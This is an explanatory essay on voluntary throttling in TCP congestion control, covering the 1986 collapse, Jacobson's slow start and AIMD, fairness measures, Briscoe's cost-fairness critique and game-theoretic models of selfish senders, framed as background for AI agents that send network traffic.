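# Voluntary throttling in TCP congestion control and what it implies for AI agents

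## How Internet senders limit their own speed

Congestion control is the set of methods that keep computers from sending more data than a network can carry. On the Internet, the endpoints, which are the computers or programs at either end of a connection, do most of this work. They lower their own sending rate when they detect signs of overload, and in most places no equipment between them forces them to. The rules are mainly part of the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), the dominant protocol for moving data across the Internet. They date from repairs that Van Jacobson and Mike Karels made at Berkeley after a series of breakdowns that began in 1986. Since then, a fairly small number of operating-system developers have written most of the code that applies these rules, and everyone else has left it alone. AI agents are programs in which a language model chooses actions, including network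 requests, to reach a goal. Unlike earlier senders, they can choose or rewrite their own behaviour. Whether voluntary throttling would work among them depends on how it works now and what has kept it working.

### Packets, queues and windows

TCP cuts data into packets and sends them through a chain of routers, which early papers call gateways. The packets of one connection make up a flow, and the link whose capacity limits the flow is its bottleneck. When packets reach the bottleneck faster than it can carry them, they wait in a queue in the router's memory. When the memory is full, the router drops whatever arrives next.

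The receiver sends back short messages called acknowledgements (ACKs) to confirm which data has arrived. The round-trip time is the time from sending a packet to getting its ACK. It includes any wait in a queue, so it rises as the network fills. If no ACK comes, the sender eventually resends the packet.

A TCP sender keeps several packets in the network at once, because waiting for each ACK before sending the next packet would be very slow on a long path. The amount of unacknowledged data it allows itself is its window, and its sending rate is roughly the window divided by the round-trip time. For example, a window of twelve 1,500-byte packets and a round-trip time of a tenth of a second give 1.44 megabits per second. A larger window raises the rate until the bottleneck is busy, and after that only lengthens the queue. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988), the paper that set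 out the Berkeley repairs, gives the example of a path that holds sixteen packets and a sender with a window of twenty-two. Six packets then sit in the queue permanently, however carefully the sender times each new one.

The window has two limits, and the smaller one applies. The receiver announces the advertised window to protect its own memory, and the sender sets the congestion window to protect the network. Early TCP had only the advertised window.

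### The collapse of October 1986

In October 1986 the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32 kilobits per second to 40 bits per second. ESnet, the laboratory's own network organisation, puts the low point at 320 bits per second, or 40 bytes, in *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*. Jacobson described the drop as a factor of a thousand, which fits the 40-bit figure better.

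Nagle (1984), in *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks*, had already described the mechanism from experience at Ford Aerospace, whose private network joined links ranging from 1,200 to 10 million bits per second. When a large transfer starts, queues grow and round-trip times climb, perhaps faster than the senders' estimates of them. Each sender assumes a packet is lost when a timer expires, so once the round trip takes longer than the timer allows, it resends packets that are still waiting in a queue. The copies join the same queue and increase the delay, so more timers expire. Eventually the routers run out of memory and drop packets, and senders transmit each packet several times before one copy gets through.

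Nagle named this state congestion collapse, in which the network is busy but delivers little useful data. It does not clear up by itself. When his team deliberately pushed their own network into it, the network stayed there. Adding router memory does not cure it either, because round trips can then grow even longer before anything is dropped, and duplicates make up a still larger share of the packets in the network. Nagle also reported that a few badly behaved hosts on the ARPANET, the Internet's forerunner, had repeatedly blocked traffic for everyone behind the same gateway.

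### Jacobson's remedy

Jacobson and Karels started from a principle they called conservation of packets, under which a connection running steadily with a full window should put a new packet into the network only when an old one has left. Each ACK is evidence that a packet has left. Packets leave the bottleneck spaced according to that link's speed, and the ACKs come back with the same spacing, so a sender that releases one packet per ACK automatically sends at the bottleneck's pace. Jacobson counted only three ways the principle could fail: the connection never reaches a steady state, the sender injects a new packet before an old one has left, or limited capacity on the path makes the steady state unreachable.

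Slow start deals with the beginning of a connection, when there are no ACKs to set the pace. The sender begins with a congestion window of one packet and adds one packet for every ACK of new data. One packet brings one ACK and a window of two, and two packets bring two ACKs and a window of four, so despite the name, the window doubles every round trip. Reaching a window of *W* packets takes log₂*W* round trips, and the sender never exceeds twice the rate the path can carry. Without slow start, a machine on a 10-megabit local network could send eight packets to a 56-kilobit line at about 200 times the line's speed. Jacobson traced a transfer between two Sun workstations with and without slow start. Without it, the transfer got 7 kilobytes per second out of an available 20 and sent some of the data five times. With slow start, it resent nothing and averaged 16 kilobytes per second, even though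 it spent the first two seconds getting up to speed.

Premature sending was a matter of the retransmission timer. The TCP specification of 1981 suggested keeping a running average of the round-trip time and waiting twice that long. But both the average and the spread of round-trip times grow steeply with load, in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the fraction of capacity in use. At 75 per cent load, round trips can vary by a factor of sixteen. A timer set at twice the average copes with loads of 30 per cent at most, and above that it fires on packets that are merely late. Jacobson's timer tracks the spread as well. With *A* as the running average, *D* as the running deviation and *M* as the latest measurement, the sender computes:

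- error = *M* − *A*
- *A* ← *A* + error/8
- *D* ← *D* + (|error| − *D*)/4
- timeout = *A* + 2*D*

The timeout stays close to the average round-trip time on a steady path and grows as delays become more variable. The sender doubles the wait each time it has to resend the same packet.

With a sound timer, a timeout nearly always means a lost packet. On most paths, far less than one per cent of packets were damaged in transit, so a lost packet nearly always meant a full queue. Loss could therefore serve as the congestion signal, and every existing network already delivered it without modification. Jacobson modelled the queue in each interval as new arrivals plus a fraction γ of the previous interval's queue, *L*ᵢ = *N* + γ*L*ᵢ₋₁. Under congestion γ is large and the queue grows exponentially, so senders must reduce their windows at least as fast, by multiplying them by a factor below one. He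 chose to increase the window by a small constant step rather than by multiplication, because overshooting is easy and queues drain slowly. The resulting rule is called additive increase, multiplicative decrease (AIMD). It adds one packet to the window per round trip when there is no congestion and halves the window when there is. It also tends to bring competing flows towards equal shares. Jacobson took the policy from work by Raj Jain and colleagues at Digital Equipment Corporation and chose the constants himself.

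Jacobson acknowledged that his reasons for the constants were informal. He halved the window after a loss because, during slow start, half the current window is the last size known to have got through without loss. In steady running, a loss probably means that a second flow has joined a link the first had to itself, leaving the first about half the capacity. He considered the one-packet increase almost certainly too large.

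To test the package, he ran four one-megabyte transfers from the laboratory to the university over one 230-kilobit-per-second line, which could carry 25 kilobytes of data per second. Under the old code, 4,000 of 11,000 packets were retransmissions. One transfer got 8 kilobytes per second, two got 5 each, and one got half a kilobyte. The remaining 6 kilobytes per second were wasted on unnecessary retransmissions. Under the new code, only 89 of 8,281 packets were retransmissions, and the transfers used the line's full capacity, with two getting 8 kilobytes per second each and two getting 4.5.

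Jacobson noted that the old senders were sending about 25 per cent more than the line could take. Had they resent only the packets that the router discarded, they would have filled the line, and he called such behavior "anti-social but not self-destructive". But they also resent data that had already arrived, which hurt their own transfers. The 1986 collapse came from bad timers, and people who installed the repair could expect faster transfers for themselves, so the collapse is poor evidence about selfish senders.

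### One window over twelve round trips

Reno, the later form of the algorithm, adds a quicker way to detect loss. When a packet goes missing and later ones arrive, the receiver repeats its last ACK for each of them. Under *TCP Congestion Control* (Allman, Paxson and Blanton, 2009), the standard for this family of algorithms, the sender treats the third duplicate ACK as a loss, resends the packet at once and halves the window. A timeout suggests that nothing is getting through, so the sender cuts the window to a single packet. The window then grows by slow start until it reaches a threshold, set to half the data outstanding at the last loss, and by one packet per round trip after that.

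Suppose a path can hold twelve packets, including those in the queue, and a sender has just timed out with sixteen packets outstanding. The sender's threshold is now eight packets and its window is one. If the receiver acknowledges every packet, the window changes as follows.

| Round trip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window (packets) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

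The window doubles every round trip until it reaches the threshold, then grows by one packet per round trip. In the ninth round trip it reaches thirteen packets, one more than the path can hold, and the router drops one. When duplicate ACKs come back, the sender resends the missing packet and cuts its window to six, half of thirteen rounded down. The window stays at six until an ACK confirms that the resent packet arrived, then starts growing again. Plotted over a longer time, the window size forms a sawtooth with a loss at every peak. The sender can find the path's limit only by repeatedly exceeding it, because spare capacity produces no signal. If another flow leaves and frees half the line, the remaining sender can detect this only by trying a larger window.

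The fall from thirteen to six is a line of code in the sender. Jacobson needed three lines for the whole congestion avoidance algorithm.

### Sender, receiver and router

The sender runs almost all of the machinery, including the congestion window, slow start, the timer and the halving of the window. The receiver supplies the information by sending acknowledgements (ACKs). Allman and colleagues ask it to acknowledge at least every second full-sized packet, never to hold an ACK back for more than half a second, to report gaps immediately, and not to send more than one ACK per arriving packet except to update its advertised window. The sender mostly has to take these reports on trust, and they affect its speed even when nobody intends it. In Jacobson's test of four transfers, two ran at 8 kilobytes per second and two at 4.5 because their receivers differed. The slower two had receivers running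 older software that acknowledged only every five to seven packets. Each ACK then released a burst of packets, bursts overflow queues, and those senders had over three times the loss rate of the others.

A plain router does very little to limit senders' speed. It forwards packets in the order they arrive and, when its memory is full, drops new arrivals regardless of who sent them. Because it keeps no record of individual flows, it cannot distinguish a sender that has just halved its window from one that has ignored the last ten losses. Jacobson wrote that endpoints could keep the total load within capacity but could not ensure that the capacity was shared fairly, because only the gateways, where flows meet, have enough information to do that. He regarded a gateway algorithm as the next big step and expected it to drop most of a misbehaving host's packets. Nagle had also wanted gateways that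 could defend themselves.

Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* traces the choice to put the control at the ends of the network to two early design goals, distributed management of resources and the ability to run over many kinds of network. Together, these goals nearly ruled out a scheme in which a computer asks the network for capacity before sending. The choice was also practical in the late 1980s because nothing inside the network had to change, only a few operating systems needed the new code, and the group of people able to change it was small.

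### CUBIC and BBR

Reno's weakness is its slow growth on fast, long paths. CUBIC, now the default in Linux, Windows and Apple systems, still uses loss as its signal and changes only the sender's code. In *CUBIC for Fast and Long-Distance Networks*, Xu, Ha and colleagues specify that after a loss the sender cuts its window to 0.7 of its size, instead of Reno's 0.5, and stores the old size as *W*max. The window then grows along a cubic curve, *W*(*t*) = 0.4(*t* − *K*)³ + *W*max, where *t* is the time in seconds since growth resumed and *K* is the time the curve needs to return to *W*max. Growth is quick at first, nearly flat around *W*max, and quick again if no new loss comes. After a loss at 1,000 packets on a path with a 0.1-second round trip, Reno needs 500 round trips, or 50 seconds, to recover, while CUBIC needs about nine seconds. CUBIC is designed to match Reno's growth on slow or short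 paths. With the same round trip and one packet lost in a thousand, both average a window of 38 packets, but at one in a million Reno averages 1,200 and CUBIC 5,926.

BBR (bottleneck bandwidth and round-trip propagation time) bases its sending speed mainly on measurements of the path. *BBR Congestion Control* (Cardwell, Swett and Beshay, 2026) describes the third version, in which the sender measures how fast the network delivers its data and records the shortest round-trip time of the last ten seconds. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of how much data the path can hold without a queue. The sender spaces its packets to match the measured delivery rate, uses the estimate to cap the data in flight, and occasionally probes for more bandwidth. It also takes loss into account, but during a probe it tolerates a loss rate of up to 2 per cent per round trip before treating the amount in flight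 as excessive. By default, it does cut back by a factor of 0.7 in round trips with loss. The argument for this tolerance is that small buffers overflow in brief bursts even on a mostly idle link, so loss no longer reliably means congestion. With 1 per cent loss and a 0.1-second round trip, CUBIC can send at most 3 megabits per second, whatever the link's capacity. The argument against it is that a Reno sender sharing the bottleneck still halves its window at losses that BBR may tolerate.

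### What the standards require

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the Internet's technical standards, requires endpoints to back off. Under the 2009 standard, a TCP sender must use slow start and congestion avoidance, and may be less aggressive than these algorithms allow but not more. Allman and colleagues explain that the Internet relies "to a considerable degree" on correct implementation to stay stable and avoid collapse. The standard defines what counts as conforming TCP but doesn't provide for inspections or penalties.

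Floyd (2000), in *Congestion Control Principles*, sets out a wider policy that also covers traffic that does not use TCP. Her test is whether a flow is "TCP-compatible", meaning that it responds to congestion signals and over time takes no more bandwidth than a conforming TCP flow would under the same conditions. A flow can pass without halving its sending rate at every loss. The policy is meant to prevent congestion collapse, including a form that Nagle had not described, in which packets use up capacity on one crowded link only to be dropped at the next. It is also meant to keep sharing fair, since in a first-come-first-served queue a flow that does not slow down can starve the rest. Floyd thought a few deviant flows among very many posed a limited risk, and she worried more about widespread deployment. A vendor could advertise a "faster TCP", rivals would follow, and congestion control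 would erode until there was effectively none. Applications could have the same effect without changing TCP by opening several connections at once, as some web browsers had. Two years earlier, Floyd and Fall (1998), in *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet*, had concluded that it was no longer possible to rely on all developers to include congestion control, and that the network itself would have to take part.

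CUBIC sometimes sends more aggressively than the 2009 standard allowed. Operating-system makers adopted it without going through the IETF's procedure for new algorithms. When the IETF put CUBIC on the standards track in 2023, after more than a decade of use, Xu and colleagues replaced the paragraph of the 2009 standard that it violated. The new paragraph refers to guidelines for evaluating new algorithms, which the IETF has since reissued as *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms* (2025). BBR has also spread before its specification was finished. It has open-source versions for TCP and for QUIC, a newer encrypted transport protocol that usually runs in application software instead of the operating system. In July 2026 the IETF's *Congestion Control Working Group (ccwg)* still listed the BBR specification as a draft.

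## Why AIMD equalises shares, and whether equal shares are fair

Raj Jain's group at Digital Equipment Corporation worked out why AIMD brings competing senders towards equal shares. In *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, Chiu and Jain (1989) compared AIMD with the other simple rules a sender could follow and found it the best. Their result holds only if every sender follows the same rule. Network researchers still disagree about whether equal shares are worth aiming for.

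### Two senders on one link

Chiu and Jain model *n* users sharing a single bottleneck. At each time step, the network compares the total load with a target and sends all users the same one-bit signal, indicating whether the link is overloaded or underloaded. Every user then adjusts its rate before the next signal comes. The users don't know the link's capacity or how many others share it. In Digital's own scheme, routers set this bit in the headers of passing packets once queues began to grow, so that senders could slow down before routers had to drop packets.

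Suppose the link has a capacity of 10 and two senders start at rates of 1 and 7. Each adds 1 per step, and both halve their rates when the total passes 10.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| Sender B | 7 | 8 | 9 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| Total | 8 | 10 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 6 |
| Gap | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |

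Adding the same amount to both rates leaves the gap between them unchanged, and halving both rates halves it. At the first overload, B's rate falls by 4.5 and A's by 1.5, and then both rise at the same pace. The gap shrinks from 6 to 3 to 1.5 and continues towards zero, while the total keeps swinging between 6 and 12.

Other rules don't equalise the shares. If both senders subtract 2 at an overload instead of halving, they go from 3 and 9 back to 1 and 7, and the gap stays at 6. If they multiply their rates both to speed up and to slow down, the ratio never changes, and B keeps seven times A's rate. Multiplying to speed up and subtracting to slow down makes the shares more unequal. From 1 and 7, growth by half gives 1.5 and 10.5, and subtracting 1 from each leaves 0.5 and 9.5, so A's rate is heading towards zero.

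Chiu and Jain measure equality with what researchers now call Jain's fairness index. For rates *x*₁ to *x*ₙ it is:

- *F* = (Σ*x*ᵢ)² / (*n* × Σ*x*ᵢ²)

Rates of 1 and 7 add up to 8, which squares to 64, and their squares add up to 50, so *F* = 64 / (2 × 50) = 0.64. If *k* of the *n* users share the link equally and the rest get nothing, the index is *k*/*n*, so it is 1 when all users have equal rates and 1/*n* when one user has the whole link. In the example, the index rises from 0.64 to 0.80 over the first two steps, stays at 0.80 through the halving and reaches 0.94 by the next overload.

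The general argument covers any rule of the form "new rate = *a* + *b* × old rate", with one pair of constants for speeding up and another for slowing down. The fairness index rises if *a*/*b* is positive and stays the same if *a* is zero. No sender can see the total rate, so each must lower its own rate at an overload, however low it already is. A positive *a* would keep the slowest senders from slowing down, and a negative *a* would make the shares less equal, so slowing down must use multiplication alone. Speeding up needs a positive *a*, and multiplying the old rate as well only delays the approach to equality. Larger steps reach the target sooner but overshoot it by more, so the step size is a compromise.

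Chiu and Jain acknowledge that they cannot guarantee convergence when users receive signals at very different intervals or after very different delays. TCP senders are in roughly that position, because a full router drops only some packets, and only the senders of those packets slow down. If only B halves at the first overload, the gap shrinks from 6 to 1.5, but if only A halves, it grows to 7.5. B has three times as many packets at risk, so the first outcome is more likely and the shares still tend towards equality, though less reliably. They may not do so when senders use different algorithms. In *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition*, Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid (2025) found that BBR and CUBIC flows on one link often never settle, and that steady-state models don't capture the resulting oscillation.

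### The square-root formula and TCP-friendliness

Flows that run the same algorithm can still get unequal shares if their round-trip times differ. The reason lies in a formula for the average rate of a Reno flow, which Mathis, Semke and colleagues (1997), in *The Macroscopic Behavior of the TCP Congestion Avoidance Algorithm*, derived from the sawtooth. If the window stands at *W* packets when a loss comes, the sender drops to *W*/2 and takes *W*/2 round trips to climb back. It sends three quarters of *W* per round trip on average, or 3*W*²/8 packets over the whole cycle, and loses one of them. The loss rate *p* is therefore 8/(3*W*²), which makes the average window about 1.22/√*p* packets. Dividing by the round-trip time (RTT) gives the rate:

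- rate ≈ 1.22 × packet size / (RTT × √*p*)

With 1,500-byte packets, a 100-millisecond round trip and one loss per thousand packets, the formula gives about 4.6 megabits per second. Quadrupling the loss rate halves the throughput. The formula applies to long transfers with light to moderate loss, where the sender avoids timeouts, always has data waiting and is never limited by the receiver's advertised window.

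If two flows have the same loss rate, one with a round trip of 200 milliseconds gets a tenth of the rate of one with a round trip of 20 milliseconds. Both senders add one packet to their windows per round trip, but the nearer sender completes ten round trips for every one the farther sender completes. Kelly (2003), in *Fairness and stability of end-to-end congestion control*, shows how this bias can affect where people build infrastructure. Suppose an operator can place a cache, a local store of popular files, behind either two short, congested links or one short, congested link and one long, empty link. Once the long link's round trip exceeds about two and a half times that of a short link, users get faster downloads from the nearer cache, even though its traffic uses two congested links instead of one. Kelly expected such choices to leave long links underused and short links overused. Illick,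 Roger and colleagues, in *Making Congestion Control Algorithms Insensitive to Underlying Propagation Delays*, describe propagation delay as a fundamental influence on how algorithms divide bandwidth, including algorithms other than Reno.

The formula also gave engineers a way to apply Floyd's idea of a TCP-compatible flow to traffic that does not use TCP. A flow is TCP-friendly if it sends no faster than a Reno flow would with the same packet size, loss rate and round-trip time. A video sender, for example, can measure its losses and round-trip times, calculate the permitted rate and send steadily at that rate, without copying Reno's sawtooth. CUBIC was designed to exceed Reno's rate on fast, long paths, so it would fail the test there.

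### Congestion as a price

AIMD had come from engineers looking for a stable rule. Kelly asked what such a rule achieves for the network as a whole, and answered in the language of economics. In his model, each link marks or drops a fraction of the packets it carries, and the fraction grows with the load. He treats that fraction as the link's price per unit of traffic. A sender pays the prices of all the links on its path. It raises its rate steadily, at a pace set by a weight *w*, and lowers it in proportion to the congestion signals it receives. The two movements balance at:

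- rate = *w* / (sum of the prices on the path)

Each sender's weight works like a budget. The sender divides it by the link's price to get its rate, so it needs no information about the other senders. If three senders with weights of 1, 1 and 2 fill a link of capacity 10, the price settles at 0.4 and their rates are 2.5, 2.5 and 5.

Kelly then supposes that each user gains a private benefit from its rate, with diminishing returns, and keeps choosing the weight that maximises its benefit minus its payment. The rates converge on the allocation that maximises total benefit minus the cost of congestion. This result requires users to be price-takers, meaning that they ignore the effect of their own traffic on the price.

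When all weights are equal, the outcome is proportionally fair, which means that if you switched to any other feasible allocation, the users' percentage gains and losses would add up to zero or less. On a single link, this gives equal shares. On longer paths, it differs from max-min fairness, the usual form of the equal-shares ideal, under which nobody can get more without taking from someone who has the same or less. Consider two links in a row, each with a capacity of 10. One long flow crosses both links, and each link also carries one short flow.

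| Allocation | Long flow | Each short flow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total throughput | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Proportional fairness | 3.3 | 6.7 | 16.7 |
| Reno, equal round-trip times | 4.1 | 5.9 | 15.9 |
| Max-min fairness | 5 | 5 | 15 |

The long flow uses capacity on both links, so every unit it sends displaces two units of other traffic. Under proportional fairness it therefore gets half the rate of a flow that uses one link. In Kelly's analysis, Reno falls between proportional and max-min fairness, but only if the round trips are equal. If the long flow's round trip is twice as long, its share falls to 2.6. That figure follows from Jacobson's decision to have senders add one packet per round trip, and nobody chose it because it was fair.

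### Briscoe's attack on counting flows

All these allocations divide capacity among flows. Briscoe (2007), in *Flow Rate Fairness*, argued that a flow has no claim to a fair share because it is only a transfer of data between two applications, and that fairness matters between people, companies and institutions. He compared calling equal flow rates fair to judging food rations by the size of the boxes without asking how many boxes each person takes home.

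Suppose two households share a link of capacity 10, and one has a single flow while the other has four. If all flows get equal rates, each gets 2, so one household gets 2 and the other gets 8. Jain's index is 1, its maximum, over the five flows, but 0.74 over the two households. Equal flow rates also ignore how long each user is active. Briscoe imagines a refugee camp where helpers divide each loaf equally among the people in the queue, and one person joins every queue. A user whose transfers run all day is like that person. In 2007 he had in mind file-sharing programs, which ran many flows for long periods. Internet service providers (ISPs) had responded with volume caps and with equipment that inspected traffic and slowed particular applications.

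Briscoe also argued that rate is the wrong thing to measure. It is a poor measure of benefit, since a bit of a text message may be worth far more to its recipient than a bit of video. It is also a poor measure of the burden on other users, because sending on an idle link does not slow them down. He proposed measuring congestion volume, which is a user's rate multiplied by the level of congestion and added up over time. If two users send 200 and 300 kilobits per second into a line that carries 450, a tenth of the traffic cannot get through. After half a second, the first has caused 10 kilobits of congestion volume and the second 15. In practice, congestion volume is the amount of a user's data that routers have dropped or marked, and it is easy to add up across flows, links and days.

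Under Briscoe's proposal, which he called cost fairness, users are accountable for the congestion they cause and may divide their capacity among their own flows as they like. He built on Kelly's earlier work but did not want to charge retail customers a fluctuating price. An ISP could instead keep its flat monthly fee and cap the congestion volume that the fee covers. To enforce this cap, it would need to know how much congestion its customers cause, but on the existing Internet only the endpoints receive this information.

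Vadim Antonov agreed with much of this on a research mailing list, but in Antonov (2007), *why fair sharing?*, he objected to the focus on costs, because ISPs maximise profit and so also care about which customers are the most profitable. The fullest reply was Floyd and Allman (2008), *Comments on the Usefulness of Simple Best-Effort Traffic*, which they presented as a separate viewpoint rather than a rebuttal. They defended rough equality between flows as an acceptable goal for ordinary traffic, though not necessarily the best one. They argued that it required nothing of routers and little of the contracts between ISPs, had worked for twenty years, and gave everyone a reasonable chance of some bandwidth. Cost fairness would need routers that mark packets, policing equipment near both ends of a connection, and new commercial terms between ISPs. Given the public argument over net neutrality,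 they also doubted that people wanted an Internet on which users get what they pay for. They found it acceptable that a user who stays online for ten hours gets the same rate as one who stays for ten minutes.

This argument is mainly about what engineers could deploy, and it does not answer the ration-box objection. Floyd and Allman concede that researchers had not agreed on what counts as a flow, how many connections one computer may open, how rates should depend on round-trip time, or whether to prefer proportional or max-min fairness. One web standard of the time set a limit of two persistent connections from a browser to a server, which amounts to a fairness rule between users written into an application. Briscoe was more convincing about what equality between flows is worth, though Floyd and Allman were more convincing about how hard it would be to replace.

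### Harm in place of fairness

Developers of a new algorithm face the narrower question of whether it is safe to release among those already in use. *Beyond Jain's Fairness Index* (Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues, 2019) argues that neither equal shares nor TCP-friendliness is the right test. Equal shares are too strict a standard, since even CUBIC flows do not always share equally with each other, and TCP-friendliness ties every new algorithm to Reno's peculiarities. Jain's index also doesn't show which algorithm gets the smaller share. If an old and a new algorithm split a link 90 to 10, the index is 0.61 whichever gets the 90, but users of the old one have grounds for complaint only if it gets the 10.

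Ware and colleagues proposed to measure harm, meaning how much worse an existing flow does once the newcomer arrives. If *x* is its performance alone and *y* its performance in company, then:

- harm = (*x* − *y*)/*x* where more is better, as with throughput
- harm = (*y* − *x*)/*y* where less is better, as with delay

In their example, Alice is on a video call when her roommate starts a large download. Her throughput falls from 15 to 10 megabits per second, a harm of 0.33, and her delay rises from 40 to 50 milliseconds, a harm of 0.2. Jain's index cannot capture the harm from delay, because users do not divide delay among themselves. The harm measure also does not penalise a new algorithm for using capacity that the old one could not have used.

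The basic idea for limiting harm is that a new algorithm should do no more harm to the old one's flows than those flows already do to each other. Ware and colleagues considered three ways to define this limit precisely. The first would allow as much harm as the worst existing case, which is too loose because one rare, disastrous combination would set the limit for every other case. The second would compare a new flow with an old flow carrying the same kind of traffic. This is too strict if large flows already take 75 per cent of a link and leave short flows 25, since no new algorithm could then give short flows a larger share. Ware and colleagues preferred the third, a symmetric limit, which lets a new flow do as much harm as an old flow in its place would either cause or suffer. In the same example, a short flow could take up to 75 per cent of the link from a large one.

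The IETF has since included the idea in its 2025 guidelines for new algorithms, under which evaluation covers whether a proposal could do more harm than those already standardised. Ware, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions*, turned harm into a practical test for long flows, but their test still relies on equal shares. When a fourth flow joins three others, equal sharing would reduce the throughput of each of the three by a quarter, so that loss is no sign of aggression. Their "relative harm" therefore subtracts it. In two of their runs with three BBR flows and one CUBIC flow, Jain's index was 0.8, while relative harm to CUBIC was −0.2 when CUBIC dominated and 0.2 when BBR dominated. Unlike Jain's index, relative harm shows which algorithm lost out. But it still counts flows, so a user who opens four is entitled to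 four shares, and Briscoe's objection applies to it as well.

### Where the theory relies on compliance

Chiu and Jain state that users "cooperate with the system", and their proof applies the same rule to every user. In the two-sender example, suppose instead that B reaches a rate of 9 and stays there while A keeps following AIMD. A halves from 3 to 1.5 and then to 0.75, adds 1, meets another overload and halves again. It ends up alternating between about 1 and 2, however long the two share the link. Halving closes the gap between two compliant senders, but here it leaves A with whatever B does not take. Floyd made the same point about real networks, where flows share a link equitably only because they all run compatible algorithms.

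Kelly's model seems to depend less on goodwill, since its users pursue their own benefit, restrained by having to pay. A user who raises its weight gets a higher rate and a larger bill. Kelly notes that in a network of cooperative users the weights could instead have no monetary consequences, and the Internet is much closer to that case. Packet loss signals a price, but no one charges it, so a sender that chose a larger weight would get more capacity for free. Briscoe therefore wanted ISPs to hold customers to a limit at the point where they connect. He remarked that nobody had an incentive to accept such a limit voluntarily, and added that users already accepted TCP's halving of its rate without being forced to.

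Floyd and Allman described the Internet of 2008 as a system in which most traffic used similar congestion control, with few if any ways to enforce it. They knew of no reports of frequent congestion collapse or intolerable unfairness, but saw no guarantee that users or applications would not exploit the lack of enforcement. The harm test has the same weakness, because Ware and colleagues left open in 2019 whether anyone should enforce a limit on harm, and how. By 2025 Google was using the third version of BBR on all its sites, although that version still had to coexist better with CUBIC before it could be standardised.

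Legout and Biersack (1999), in *Beyond TCP-Friendliness*, observed that applications that don't use TCP can often improve their own performance by not being TCP-friendly, at a severe cost to TCP flows. Instead of relying on cooperation, they proposed to assume that all users are selfish and have the network schedule flows fairly.

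## What game theory predicts when senders are selfish

Game theory analyses choices whose results depend on what others choose. Researchers who apply it to congestion control treat each sender as a player that sets its own throttle to get as much capacity as it can, then work out what happens to the network. In some of their models the network collapses, while in others every sender gets about as much capacity as before. The outcome depends mostly on how routers queue packets and how much a lost packet hurts its sender.

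### What one defector gains

A sender defects when it ignores or weakens the agreed throttle for its own gain. One simple way is to keep TCP's additive increase but cut the window by less after a loss. Suppose two senders with the same round-trip time share a bottleneck, and both lose packets at the same time, once every *T* round trips. Each adds one packet per round trip, so each window grows by *T* packets between losses. In steady state, each window must also shrink by *T* packets at each loss.

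- The honest sender cuts by half, so *T* is half its peak. Its window moves between *T* and 2*T* and averages 1.5*T*.
- The defector cuts by one eighth, so *T* is an eighth of its peak. Its window moves between 7*T* and 8*T* and averages 7.5*T*.

The defector therefore averages five times the honest sender's rate. For a sender that adds *a* packets per round trip and cuts its window by a fraction *d*, the general formula is:

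- average window = *a* × *T* × (1/*d* − 1/2)

If the path holds 100 packets, including those in the queue, two honest senders each reach a peak window of 50 packets, and losses occur every 25 round trips. When one defects, its window moves between 70 and 80 packets and the other's between 10 and 20, with a loss every 10 round trips. If the honest sender then copies the defector, their windows are equal again, but losses occur roughly every six round trips.

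The factor of five depends on both senders losing packets at the same moments. If every packet instead has the same chance *p* of being dropped, the defector loses packets more often because it has more of them in the network. The derivation that Mathis and colleagues used for Reno then gives an average window of √(*a*(1 − *d*/2)/(*dp*)), and the defector's advantage falls to √5, or about 2.2. A sender that cuts its window by only one eighth isn't defecting if it also adds only a fifth of a packet per round trip, because its average then equals Reno's under both assumptions. *Evolutionary game of N competing AIMD connections* (2017) points out that both the increase *a* and the cut *d* can be changed even within AIMD. Published algorithms have changed them in both directions, with HighSpeed TCP more aggressive than Reno and Vegas less so.

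Users can also defect by opening several connections at once, as Floyd had warned. Zhang, Towsley and Gong (2005), in *TCP Connection Game*, give the share of a user *i* who opens *n*ᵢ connections with round-trip time *R*ᵢ as:

- share = (*n*ᵢ/*R*ᵢ) / Σ(*n*ⱼ/*R*ⱼ)

Suppose ten users with equal round-trip times share a link of 100 megabits per second. With one connection each, they get 10 megabits per second apiece. If one user opens four connections, that user holds four of the thirteen connections and gets about 31 megabits per second, while the other nine drop to 7.7 each. The defector gains 21 megabits per second, and each of the others loses only 2.3, which they might not notice.

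### Queues that reward overuse

A sender gains by defecting because a plain router serves packets in order of arrival. Suppose nine hosts each send 10 megabits per second into a 100-megabit line and a tenth sends 200. The line can carry about a third of what arrives, so each host gets about a third of its traffic through. The tenth host gets 69 megabits per second and the others 3.4 each. Nagle (1985) concluded in *On Packet Switches With Infinite Storage* that the best strategy for each host is very bad for the network as a whole.

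Nagle illustrated how bad overload can get with a router that never runs out of memory. At the time, each packet had a limited lifetime, 15 seconds by default, and every router it passed through took off at least one second. Under overload, the queue grows until packets wait for almost their whole lifetime. Those that get out have one second left, so the next router discards them. The first link is fully busy, but no packets reach their destination. When he tried this on his own network, 916 packets piled up in the queue, but the TCP connection timed out before the wait reached the limit. The test showed that the queue builds up, but not that every packet is lost.

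Nagle sorted the possible remedies into three kinds. Cooperation works for small groups but tends to break down as they grow. Authority works where behaviour is easy to monitor, but it is hard to define a well-behaved host by what an outsider can observe. What he called a market solution changes the rules so that hosts benefit from behaving well. He did not expect automation by itself to help, since a computer follows the strategy its programmers chose, which may be optimised for that computer alone. Brazil had already banned telephone equipment that rapidly redialled failed calls because of the trouble it caused, and one popular workstation maker seemed to be tuning its network software in a similarly selfish way.

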